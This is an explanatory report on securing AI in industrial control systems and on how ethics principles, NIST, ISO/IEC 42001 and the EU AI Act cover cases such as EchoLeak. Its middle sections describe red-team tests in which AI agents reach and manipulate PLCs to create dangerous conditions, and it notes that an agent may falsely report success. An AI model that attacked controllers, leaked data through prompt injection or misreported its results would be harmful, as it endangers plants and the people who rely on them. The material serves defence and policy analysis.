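A model that only watches a plant can miss an attack, but it cannot open a valve. Other AI systems schedule repairs, advise operators or adjust the controls themselves. Nine security agencies from seven countries dealt with all of these uses in CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide for owners and operators of critical infrastructure that came out on 3 December. It has four principles:

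1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to work with it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and what it would mean for the plant's data, vendors and existing equipment.
3. Set up governance, meaning clear responsibilities, regular audits and thorough testing.
4. Build in human oversight and a safe way for the AI system to fail.

The second principle could end some projects early, because the agencies want owners to check whether an established technology already meets the need before they try a newer and more complicated one.

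### Ten risks, most of which need no attacker

The guide lists ten risks and notes that the list is incomplete.

| Risk | How it could harm a plant |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | An attacker manipulates the model, its data or its software to cause a wrong result or get around a safety measure |
| Data quality | The model learns from poor sensor data, or an attacker uses the collected data to plan a more precise attack |
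| Drift | A change in the production process makes the model less accurate |
| Lack of explainability | Engineers cannot tell why the model gave a result, so recovery takes longer |
| Operator workload | False alarms distract operators or cause needless shutdowns |
| Regulatory compliance | The owner cannot produce the audit trail that a regulator requires |
| Dependency | Operators overlook what the AI overlooks, and forget how to run equipment without it |
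| Interoperability | Older equipment uses protocols or data formats that the AI system cannot handle |
| Complexity | Additional components make faults harder to trace |
| Reliability | The model makes a bad decision or invents a plausible falsehood |

Only the first is mainly about attackers. The others can arise in ordinary operation, but several would also make an attack worse. For example, operators who have stopped checking a model's advice are less likely to notice when someone tampers with it.

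### Why language models should not make safety decisions

In the guide, "safety" always means physical safety. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant, because it may not be reliable enough and can invent false information.

A conventional safety system might open a relief valve when the pressure in a tank passes 10 bar. An engineer can simulate 9.9 bar and 10.1 bar and confirm that the valve opens only at the higher pressure. A language model may give different responses to the same reading, because developers usually build some randomness into its output. Its response also depends on all the other text in its context, so no short series of tests would cover every case. The model may also be too slow for processes that need a response within a fraction of a second.

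A plant could restrict a language model to cautious actions, for example by letting it request a shutdown but not prevent one. This would be safer than giving it full control, but the model would still be making safety decisions, and the agencies warn that false alarms from AI could cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents.

The sentence is less clear about advice. In the earlier chemical plant example, a technician raised a pump's shut-off pressure because the assistant had issued the order. The plant's managers might have believed they were following the rule, because a person made the final adjustment. The agencies do warn that false information given to decision-makers can lead to unsafe conditions. A stricter version of the rule would require an engineer to review every change to a safety limit from scratch, whoever or whatever proposed it.

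### A generator, from business case to daily use

The guide illustrates the second principle with a fictional organisation that wants AI to predict when an industrial generator will fail, because breakdowns cause a lot of downtime and expensive repairs. The goal is to detect a likely failure 30 days ahead, using past sensor readings and maintenance records.

The organisation sets three targets: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure of how productively a machine runs. It also sets limits on the system:

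- The organisation must protect the collected data in storage and in transit, and log every access or change.
- Collecting the data must not use more than 80% of the network's capacity.
- False alarms must be rare, and every alarm must include enough context for an operator to act on it.

The only risk the example lists is that a wrong prediction could lead the organisation to replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be worse, particularly if staff had cut back on inspections because they trusted the model. The example lists the operations team, the repair staff and the equipment's owners as key stakeholders but omits cyber security staff, although the guide elsewhere calls their involvement vital.

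The guide does not quantify "rare", so an owner has to work out a number. Suppose a company has 20 generators, each of which fails about once in five years. Four failures a year, at 72 hours each, would cause 288 hours of downtime. The model checks every generator once a day, or 7,300 times a year. If 1% of the checks produce a false alarm, and each resulting inspection stops a generator for four hours, the inspections would cause 292 hours of downtime, slightly more than the failures.

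At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the inspections take only 29 hours. If the model then catches two of the four failures early, and a planned repair takes 12 hours instead of 72, the company saves 120 hours. Subtracting the inspections leaves a net saving of 91 hours, or 32% of the original downtime, which is enough to meet the target. If the model catches only one failure, the net saving is 31 hours, or 11%, which misses the target. The agencies ask for this kind of comparison in general terms when they tell operators to weigh false alarms against the number of real faults.

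The guide's advice on monitoring again uses predictive maintenance as its example. The model in this example can read plant data but cannot change anything. A separate statistical check looks for unusual predictions, the operators' normal screens show the model's performance, and a log records its inputs and outputs. Specialists also periodically attack the system to find weaknesses.

An intruder might still falsify a vibration sensor so that a failing generator appears healthy. The historian would record the false reading, the model would use it, and the statistical check might not flag another prediction of good health. Because the model has read-only access, the result would be a missed repair rather than a direct command to the machine. Setting a maximum interval between physical inspections, whatever the model predicts, would limit how long the deception could last. The agencies also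 suggest training staff to check AI results against other evidence, including voltage readings and their own senses.

### How data should leave the plant

A new data link is often the largest change an AI project makes to a plant's security. The agencies favour pushing data out over giving the AI system a standing login. Where data has to cross into the business network, they recommend one-way transfer through a staging area whose traffic the owner can audit. They also prefer sending only the measurements or summaries the model needs.

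Suppose an intruder takes over the outside service that runs the generator model:

| Type of link | What the intruder could do |
|---|---|
| The service has a standing login to the plant | Read data, send false advice and try to reach other machines in the plant |
| The plant pushes out its full sensor records | Read detailed data and send false advice |
| The plant pushes out daily summaries | Read limited data and send false advice |

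Only the first link gives the intruder a route to the controllers, and attackers already use remote connections heavily. SANS (2025), a survey by a company that sells security training, found that unauthorised access from outside accounted for half of the incidents that industrial organisations reported. Only 13% of the organisations had fully introduced advanced controls on remote access.

A one-way link has drawbacks. The model's advice has to come back by another route, such as a web page that a maintenance planner reads in the office. If the model runs inside the plant, someone has to bring in its updates and check them for tampered model files.

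Data also needs protection after it leaves the owner's systems. The agencies want owners to know where their vendors store it, who can see it and whether a foreign government could demand it. Pressure and temperature readings usually lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain patterns for years that could reveal how a company makes its product.

### What owners should ask of vendors

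Equipment makers are building AI into their devices, so owners will acquire some AI without starting a separate project for it. The agencies advise owners to use contracts to find out which AI features a product has, what software it contains and where its models run. A vendor should also tell customers if it discovers that its AI can give improper advice or take an inappropriate action. This goes beyond ordinary reporting of security flaws, since a model can give dangerous advice without having a flaw an attacker could exploit.

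Owners should ask whether the product can work on site without a constant internet connection, and they should be able to turn off its AI features. They may also want to forbid the vendor from training models on their data.

A plant may have little power to insist on any of this. In SANS's 2026 survey of 696 industrial security professionals, 58% said their organisation would shut down or be unable to operate within a year if its main automation vendor disappeared. Only 10% said it could continue indefinitely. Changing vendors would take one to three years for 42% of respondents and three to five years for another 28%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*. Such a customer cannot easily threaten to leave over a contract clause. It has more influence before it buys the equipment, or if it negotiates alongside other customers.

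### Testing, oversight and a way back

The agencies recommend testing in stages. Early tests can use simple simulations, which are quick to repeat. Later tests should use realistic equipment outside the working plant, including real controllers connected to a simulated process. The AI system should go into the plant for further testing only after these stages. Simulations have limits, as shown by the attack detectors that did much worse on a real sodium facility, but they can reveal delays and incompatible equipment before these affect production.

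How much human oversight is practical depends on what the AI system does. A maintenance planner who receives a recommendation about a generator has days to consider it and can use the plant's normal procedure for approving changes. An AI system that adjusts a pump every ten seconds would make 8,640 decisions a day, and nobody could properly approve each one. The agencies advise limiting such active control because a problem can become serious before an operator knows about it. Where owners allow it, the guide recommends requiring a person to step in under certain conditions, such as when a reading passes a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading.

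An engineer might let the AI choose a tank level between 40% and 60% to save electricity, while the PLC rejects any value outside that range. If the AI stopped responding or sent a target of 90%, the PLC would return to a fixed target of 50% and alert an operator. The operator would have to handle one unusual event instead of thousands of routine ones. The log should record the AI under its own identity.

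The guide also calls for a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's results have to be before the plant stops using it, and their emergency plans should include steps for bypassing or replacing it. The company can easily go back to servicing the generator on a fixed schedule, but a plant that has redesigned its process around an AI controller may have no older method to return to.

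Conventional automation is a safe fallback only if it still works properly. If an intruder has altered the PLC, turning off the AI leaves the plant under the control of the altered device. Operators then have to run the equipment by hand or stop it safely. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose these skills, so staff would need to practise them regularly.

### What AI agents can do to a controller

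Attackers also have AI, and evidence about how well it handles industrial equipment has grown quickly since the guide came out. Alspach (2026) reports in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that the specialist knowledge and effort needed to attack industrial systems have often discouraged hackers, and that security experts think AI is removing this barrier.

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) tested this with real PLCs from four manufacturers, each connected to four simulated processes: a single tank, a heater, a combined mixing and evaporation process, and a system of four linked tanks. An agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as overfilling a tank. It was not told how to communicate with the PLC or which stored values controlled the process. It had up to 100 actions and one hour, and it succeeded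 if it held the dangerous condition for 30 seconds.

Before the test, the researchers ran each combination of PLC and process for an hour without an agent to check that it stayed within normal limits. They also used a script written with inside knowledge to confirm that the harmful goal was achievable. They scored the agents from network and process records because an agent might wrongly report success. Five models each attempted all 16 combinations three times, for a total of 240 runs.

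| Stage | Runs that reached it (of 240) |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 |
| Changed a value in the PLC | 141 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full dangerous condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

The overall success rate was 31%. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models each succeeded in between five and 15. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once on all 16 combinations, but succeeded all three times on only nine of them.

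Unfamiliar equipment stopped many of the agents. Of the 98 runs that never read any data, 96 involved just two of the four PLCs. Three of the models never read data from either one, but GPT 5.5 did in 16 of 24 attempts, so unfamiliar equipment is already weak protection against the best model in the test. Once an agent could read from a PLC, it could nearly always change something too. The main lesson for plant owners is to keep outsiders from reaching the controllers over the network, which is the purpose of pushing data out.

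The physical process was a second obstacle. Among runs that changed a relevant value, 25 of 34 succeeded with the single tank but only 11 of 33 with the four linked tanks, where the agent had to fill one tank while keeping another within a narrow range. The controllers kept acting to correct the disturbance, and some processes had protective limits that worked against the agent. These results support keeping protective systems separate from the AI and its network link. The failed runs were not necessarily harmless, since 40 of them held a warning condition for at least five seconds.

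Once agents had changed a relevant value, they succeeded 64% of the time with detailed information about the process and 44% with less. A detailed copy of a plant's readings on a vendor's server could therefore help an attacker who had found another way to reach the controllers. This is a good reason to send the vendor summaries instead of detailed readings where summaries are enough, even over a one-way link.

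The agents started with a connection to the PLC, so the experiment does not show how often they could break into a plant. The processes were simplified, and no human operators were there to intervene. On the other hand, the models had only an hour, and OpenAI has since released more capable ones.

### From the edge of the network to the equipment

A laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in October 2026 covered the earlier part of an attack. Researchers placed AI agents in an unfamiliar, isolated industrial network. The agents met every objective in eight scenarios, found other approaches when blocked, and moved physical equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised point at the network's edge to the industrial control network. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI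 breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) includes manipulating the equipment in that time, which would make the result more alarming.

A perfect score in a company's own laboratory is a poor estimate of the success rate in real plants, because the result depends heavily on how well the laboratory separated its networks. Booz Allen also sells defences against such attacks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* notes that Booz Allen released a separate ranking of models by hacking ability alongside a product meant to mislead attackers' AI.

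The speed matters even if the success rate is overstated. In SANS's 2026 survey, organisations detected 41% of their incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years. An owner who plans to cut an AI link when something looks wrong may therefore act far too late. Limits that work even if nobody notices the attack, such as a link that carries data in only one direction, are more dependable.

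A third test measured planning alone. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in 2,520 attempts at complete plans, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that the researchers considered among the most capable succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts. Frenos did not name the models. A good plan does not guarantee a successful attack, but plants have reason to worry about poor plans too, because unexpected commands from a failed attempt can disrupt sensitive equipment.

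CISA has warned that attackers are using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026). The attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices that anyone can reach from the internet. An AI feature that needs its own internet connection could add another such device. Owners can check for this before they turn the feature on, without any special defence against AI.

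### Zero trust inside the plant

The December guide focuses on keeping the AI system from becoming a way into the plant. US guidance from April 2026 applies zero trust to OT. Booz Allen's *Velocity* (2026) describes zero trust as trusting no device or user account automatically and assuming that a breach has already happened.

For the generator project, this would mean that the historian checked which program sent each request, even when the request came from a computer inside the plant, and let that program only read the generator's data. If an intruder got into the computer that sends data to the AI service, the other machines would still reject commands from it.

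Old controllers make this difficult, because many cannot check who sent a message. An owner can put a newer device in front of them that checks messages for them, but it adds cost and delay, and operators may lose control of the process if it fails. The owner therefore has to decide whether the controller should accept local commands when the checks stop working.

Adopting zero trust in name is not enough either. Binance had a zero-trust framework for years before thieves used one engineer's computer to reach two others. *Velocity* raises a similar concern about OT, asking how agencies can go beyond complying with zero-trust requirements and keep operations running under attack.

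### How long people could run a plant by hand

If all these controls fail, the plant needs people who can run it without its central control system. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the OT Cyber Coalition, focuses mainly on this kind of resilience. The coalition held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and wrote 18 recommendations for the US government. The report cites a SANS figure that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

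In the original survey, 15% of respondents said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). The 15% figure therefore does not mean that the other 85% of plants would fail. The large share who did not know is still a problem, because a plant cannot rely on a fallback that nobody has tried.

Senior executives were much more confident. SANS asked them separately what would happen if an attacker fully compromised their office IT. All who answered expected production to continue, with 62% expecting to run on manual controls for a while. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups answered different questions and SANS did not disclose how many executives took part. But only 14% of the executives reported routine technical testing, and only 58% of their emergency exercises required plant managers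 and frontline operators to attend.

Even 48 hours may be too short. Hinton reports that 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey took the facility or system down for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. Many plants also depend on a few experienced people. According to 68% of respondents, losing one or two of them would delay the response to an incident or put it at severe risk. If AI takes over routine decisions, younger staff will have fewer chances to learn what those people know.

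The question was about continuing production, but not every plant has to keep producing to be safe. Some chemical processes are too fast or complicated for people to control by hand, but operators may be able to stop them safely. A water supplier has less choice, because its customers need water every day. Before connecting AI to its controls, the chemical plant should practise a shutdown with its screens switched off, and the water supplier should find out how many people it takes to run the pumps for a week.

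Several of the seven vendors that sponsored the survey sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. This is a reason for some caution, although a finding about manual operation does not obviously help sell those tools.

### Voluntary advice or binding rules

The guide ends with a disclaimer that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary". It sets no penalty for an owner who connects an AI system to the plant with a standing login and skips the tests, though laws may still apply.

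Many owners are also unable to follow the advice fully. The agencies ask them to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, but only 13% of respondents to the 2026 survey had full visibility across their IT and OT networks, and 43% named budget as the main barrier to improving it. An owner who does not know which devices are on the network can hardly know which of them contain AI, or whether the new data link is the only way into it.

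Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls for the government to put critical infrastructure on a "binding readiness clock". According to ExecutiveBiz, the firm proposes enforceable deadlines for each sector, by which operators would have to show they were ready for AI-enabled attacks. Booz Allen has a commercial interest here too, because companies facing a deadline would probably buy more security services.

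Some independent evidence supports binding rules. A Chinese-hosted copy of SANS's 2025 survey, *2025年ICS/OT安全现状调查报告* (2025), reports that sites under mandatory rules had about as many incidents as others but roughly 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts. This would be consistent with regulation helping plants contain attacks rather than prevent them. But regulated sites may also be larger and have more money for security, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

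The case against binding rules is that they would quickly become outdated and suit some sites badly. The guide notes that AI standards are changing fast and that current international ones are written mostly for IT. A rule written in 2025 might have treated an unfamiliar controller as a meaningful barrier, and the PLCBench results would have undermined that assumption within a year. A single limit on response time could be too strict for a reservoir and too loose for a turbine. A small water company might also spend its whole security budget on paperwork when it most needed to take an old controller off the internet.

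This argument is strongest against rules that prescribe particular technology. A rule could instead require a plant to show once a year that it can disconnect its AI system and either keep running or stop safely. This test would remain useful when the models changed, and each site could choose its own method. It would cost money, and a badly planned test could itself cause an outage. Regulators could reduce that risk by accepting tests on spare equipment or during planned maintenance, when the plant has already stopped.

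## Ethics principles, management standards and the EU AI Act set against the cases

The nine agencies wrote their advice for people who run pumps and generators. Most organisations that adopt AI begin with a more general document, such as a statement of ethical principles or a risk policy based on a published framework. Critics say these principles and policies leave security risks unaddressed, so an organisation could follow them fully and still suffer an attack like EchoLeak or the Binance theft.

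An ethics-only framework states values, such as fairness or avoiding harm. A policy-only framework also assigns roles and requires reviews and records, but it does not set limits that software enforces.

Separating three levels makes the complaint easier to test. A principle states a goal. A process duty requires people to do some work, such as assessing a risk. A checkable control is a limit that someone can test on the running system. The table gives an example of each for the invented company whose assistant could change all 40 engineers' computers.

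| Level | Example | How an auditor would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The company protects its systems from misuse | Find the statement on the company's website |
| Process duty | A manager reviews the assistant's permissions every year | Ask for the signed review |
| Checkable control | The management system rejects any change that the engineer asking could not make personally | Log in as one engineer, ask the assistant to change a colleague's computer, and confirm that nothing happens |

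The company could follow the principle and complete the review and still leave the assistant able to change all 40 computers. The manager may have looked at that permission and approved it.

### Where security appears in ethics guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies, and sorted their contents into 11 principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. The researchers counted security under non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, rather than as a separate principle. Non-maleficence appeared in 60 documents, but it also includes safety, protection and prevention, so the figure does not show how many documents discussed security.

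In these guidelines, "harm" mostly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. Jobin and colleagues cite six documents that mention malicious hacking or cyberwarfare, and two that recommend access control to protect privacy. "Integrity" usually referred to people's bodies and minds, or to honest conduct, but one document recommended checking the integrity of AI systems over time to build trust.

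Some guidelines also called for tests, audits and built-in security, but their advice was too general for an engineer to act on. All 84 guidelines predate ChatGPT, so nobody could have expected them to cover prompt injection.

Vague principles matter less in a field whose members reliably turn them into practice. Medicine does this fairly well. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that AI development lacks four things that help doctors:

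- a common aim, backed by a duty to put the patient's interests first
- a long professional history with settled norms
- proven methods for turning principles into practice
- strong legal and professional accountability

Mittelstadt is mainly concerned with words such as "fairness" and "dignity", which reasonable people interpret in conflicting ways. This part of the argument is weaker for security, because two engineers with opposite political views will agree on whether a file matches its hash. They may still disagree about how much usefulness to give up for safety. For example, an assistant that ignores outside email protects company files better but gives worse answers, and a principle of avoiding harm does not settle whether to accept that tradeoff.

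The argument about accountability applies fully to security. Mittelstadt considers it unacceptable that users must rely on developers' consciences or fear of bad publicity. Copilot's customers were in roughly that position in early 2025, when only Microsoft could fix the flaw.

Mittelstadt also warns that voluntary declarations give politicians a reason not to regulate. The EU is a partial counterexample. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethical principles in 2019 and a checklist called ALTAI in 2020, and the EU still adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024.

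### What the two voluntary frameworks require

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. It organises risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For the insurer's fraud scorer, this could mean naming someone responsible for it, working out what could go wrong, testing it, and dealing with the problems found. "Secure and resilient" is one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that the framework describes outcomes and leaves the methods open. A hospital and a bank can therefore both use it, but it does not specify what permissions an assistant's account should have.

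In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists 12 areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. The profile covers prompt injection and leakage of sensitive data, the two main elements of EchoLeak. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) suggests turning the profile's proposals into goals and pass marks for simulated attacks.

A developer who did this would have had good reason to test whether an email could make an office assistant leak data. But Microsoft already knew about prompt injection and had built a classifier against it. EchoLeak worked because of smaller gaps in the link filter and the list of permitted image sources, which naming the risk in a framework would not have revealed.

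ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. "Control" is meant broadly and can include a documented procedure. Accredited bodies can certify an organisation, usually for three years with annual audits. According to Dhiman, the standard governs how the organisation works, whereas the AI Act regulates particular systems. A certificate is therefore much better evidence that a company has a way of managing AI risks than that its assistant resists an attack.

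Annual audits are also slow to catch changes. If an administrator loosens a permission on a random day, the next audit is six months away on average. At Binance, the theft came nine days after attackers took over the engineers' computers.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) points out that an organisation can follow the NIST framework fully and still not know whether a system is safe enough to use in a hospital or on a power grid. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where regulators issue airworthiness certificates. A certificate for AI would give a clearer answer, but it would be hard to base on evidence. Aircraft designs change slowly, while a company may replace the model behind its assistant several times a year, and nobody can list every wording an attacker might try on the new model.

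### Article 15 and its postponed deadline

The AI Act is binding law, and most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. The main list of these systems covers AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit assessment and running critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, adversarial examples and model poisoning, which here means tampering with ready-made components that a developer uses in training.

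This is more specific than a principle, but the article does not name the measures. It sets no number of poisoned documents that a model must withstand, and does not specify whether developers must keep provenance records or compare two models' answers. It does not name prompt injection either, although a general duty to resist outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses would probably cover it.

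No developer has to comply with Article 15 yet. The duties for systems on the main high-risk list were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for these systems now start on 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. AI built into products that already have EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect.

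According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, some other duties began on 2 December 2026, including rules on marking synthetic content from older systems. These duties do not deal with the attacks in Article 15.

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. If a developer follows one, their system is legally presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. The Commission announced the first, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It covers quality management for high-risk systems. It can make a developer's work more orderly, but a quality management standard is unlikely to include a test of resistance to poisoning.

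The people who write these standards will decide much of what Article 15 means in practice, but outsiders have trouble following their work. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

Even after 2028, Article 15 will not cover every case. A general office assistant such as Copilot is not high-risk unless someone adapts it to a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants. Binance's internal tool would probably fall outside the list too. AI that protects a water supply can be high-risk, but the Act's 2024 preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so the water plant's attack detector may not qualify.

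### How researchers have scored the frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), a study from the University of Guelph in Canada, tries to quantify the gaps in the NIST framework, ALTAI and a data protection toolkit from the UK's privacy regulator. Five researchers read the documents line by line and listed every recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. For example, the toolkit suggests mapping data flows but does not require it.

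The researchers scored each concern by multiplying its likelihood, rated from 1 to 5, by its severity, rated from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then reviewed some of the concerns, and at least three had to agree before the researchers kept one. The final list had 136 concerns.

According to the paper's abstract, the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. The researchers calculated this figure by dividing the number of concerns they rated high or extremely high by the number of all concerns they found, so it isn't the share of risks that the framework misses. A framework with one serious concern and no others would score 100%, which is worse than the 50% for a framework with 50 serious and 50 minor concerns. The figure also disagrees with the paper's table, in which 17 of the 28 concerns about the NIST framework, or 61%, are high. For ALTAI, the table lists 78 concerns,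 but the text gives 28.

The study's explanation is more useful than its percentages. It traces many of the concerns to vague instructions and points out that organisations use ethics and privacy checklists as security guides, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) identifies ten causes of security failure in government bodies that use AI, and rates whether each of five frameworks covers each cause fully, partly or not at all. Only six of the 50 ratings were "full". None of the frameworks covered employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved.

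NIST's general cybersecurity framework and ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, received full marks for supply chains. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 received only partial marks. A company worried about tampered model files may therefore get more help from ordinary security standards than from those written for AI.

Salahuddin and colleagues based the ratings on their own reading of the texts and plan to consult experts later. At least one rating is doubtful. They give the AI RMF full marks for making AI decisions understandable, citing an "Explain" function that the framework doesn't have.

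The third comparison comes from Cisco, which sells security products. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates Cisco's framework and four alternatives on seven dimensions. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven, while the four alternatives get three "Yes" ratings in total. One of the dimensions is "unified integration", which was Cisco's reason for writing a new framework. An appendix explains Cisco's view of each alternative, but the report gives no scoring rules.

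The appendix is right that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, does not prescribe controls, and that the AI RMF lacks the detail security staff need for daily work. Cisco's list of 40 attack techniques includes sensor spoofing and the abuse of delegated authority, which match the water plant and Binance cases well. A team could use the list to think of attacks it would otherwise have missed, but would then have to choose a defence for each.

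Other comparisons also end by proposing a new framework. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) finds that existing frameworks each cover only part of the problem, and offers its own assessment method. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) finds that none provides a single model for governing agents while they run, and proposes one. Anyone proposing a framework has a reason to find gaps in the existing ones. Still, the comparisons mostly agree on where the gap is, and NIST would have little to dispute, since it deliberately left the methods open.

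### The five cases set against the frameworks

For each case, the table uses one control that would have stopped or greatly limited the failure. "Control" means that the text requires that control, and "process" means that it calls for work that might lead to it. "Neither" means that the text does neither or does not apply.

| Case and control | Ethics guidelines | NIST AI RMF with its generative AI profile | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, Article 15 |
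|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak: keep outside email out of answers about company matters | Neither | Process | Process | Neither, because the assistant is not high-risk |
| Binance: let the tool do only what the person asking is allowed to do | Neither | Process | Process | Neither, because the tool is probably not high-risk |
| Poisoned data: trace every training record to its writer, and remove a bad writer's records | Neither | Process | Process | Process, for high-risk systems |
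| Tampered files: accept only formats that cannot run code | Neither | Process | Process | Process, for high-risk systems |
| Deceived detector: check the reading against a sensor with its own cable and controller | Neither | Process | Process | Possibly neither, because the detector serves only cybersecurity |

No framework requires any of the five controls. Some of the ratings are debatable. A few ethics guidelines recommend audits or data checks, which could count as processes. Article 15 is hard to rate because it requires results as well as work, and a regulator might later decide that only a particular control is good enough.

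The chance that a process would have prevented the harm also varies widely between cases. An engineer required to assess the risks of downloading models would soon find the advice to avoid pickle files, so a process would probably have prevented the harm from a tampered file. A review at Binance might have had less effect, because the company had knowingly loosened some permissions to speed up its use of AI. With EchoLeak, customers could have done little through their own processes except decide whether to use Copilot at all.

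### What policies do that software cannot

People have to choose a control, pay for it and notice when it stops working, and frameworks can make sure that someone has this job. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, developers of the most capable models must assign four responsibilities, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department. These are overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

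Technical controls lapse when nobody has these responsibilities. A simple test would have shown that Copilot was ignoring confidentiality labels in two mail folders, but only if someone had the job of running it. The insurer's register of approved model hashes is useful only while somebody keeps it current. Someone regularly reviewing Microsoft's permitted image sources might have checked which of them could forward requests to other servers.

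Before relying on software controls, a company also needs someone with the authority to deny a tool access that its users want, because an access control system enforces whatever permissions the company chooses, including bad ones.

One defence of general frameworks, as of the voluntary plant guidance, is that detailed rules go out of date. If a 2024 rule had required every company to scan its models with Picklescan, both of the malicious files that ReversingLabs found would have passed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends standards that are measurable but stay closely tied to changing threats. These aims conflict because a measurable requirement often names a particular test, and attackers adapt to pass it.

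As in the plant, the defence is weaker against rules that require a result but let the company choose the method. For example, the engineer's test in the first table would work unchanged if the company replaced its assistant with a different model.

General frameworks can also acquire legal force. Dhiman notes that Colorado's first AI law, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, let companies cite the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 in their defence. Such a rule gives companies a reason to adopt a framework, but it may also encourage them to produce only enough documentation to satisfy a court.

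### Turning a duty into a rule that software enforces

According to *Beyond Task Success* (2026), the missing step is to decide where software should check an approval limit, how it should block an unsafe action, and what evidence it should keep. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes writing such decisions in a form that software can read. Each rule specifies the actor, the action, its target and the condition, and whether to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. An exception needs a named approver and an expiry date. The card also links its contents to the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, so an auditor can see which requirements it addresses.

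The invented company could write a rule that forbids the assistant to change any computer that does not belong to the engineer asking. A program can check that the card is complete and consistent, but not that the rule is sensible, so a card that let every engineer change all 40 computers could pass.

The management system also has to check each command against the card, because a prompt injection might cause the model to break a rule that is only given to it as text.

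Standards bodies have also begun to write more technical documents. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of control overlays for AI. An overlay adapts controls from NIST's existing security catalogue to a particular use, such as a company's generative AI assistant or a group of agents. The catalogue already includes least privilege and checks for unauthorised changes to software. An overlay can spell out what these mean for an agent's account or a file of model weights, so its requirements are nearly specific enough to check.

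NIST followed this in December 2025 with a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It is based on NIST's general cybersecurity framework and describes outcomes, so an organisation still has to choose the controls to achieve them.

ETSI, a European standards body, has a similar standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to disposal. It developed from a UK government code of practice. Under that code, organisations should give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and developers should publish hashes of the model components they release. Limited permissions would address the most likely weakness in the Binance case, but published hashes would help only against files swapped after release.

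The exact fix for EchoLeak depended on how Copilot retrieved and displayed text, so a general standard could hardly have prescribed it. A standard could, however, require developers to show that text from an outsider cannot cause private data to leave the system. Current methods cannot prove this for every possible email, but a tester could check each route out of the system, including images and links.

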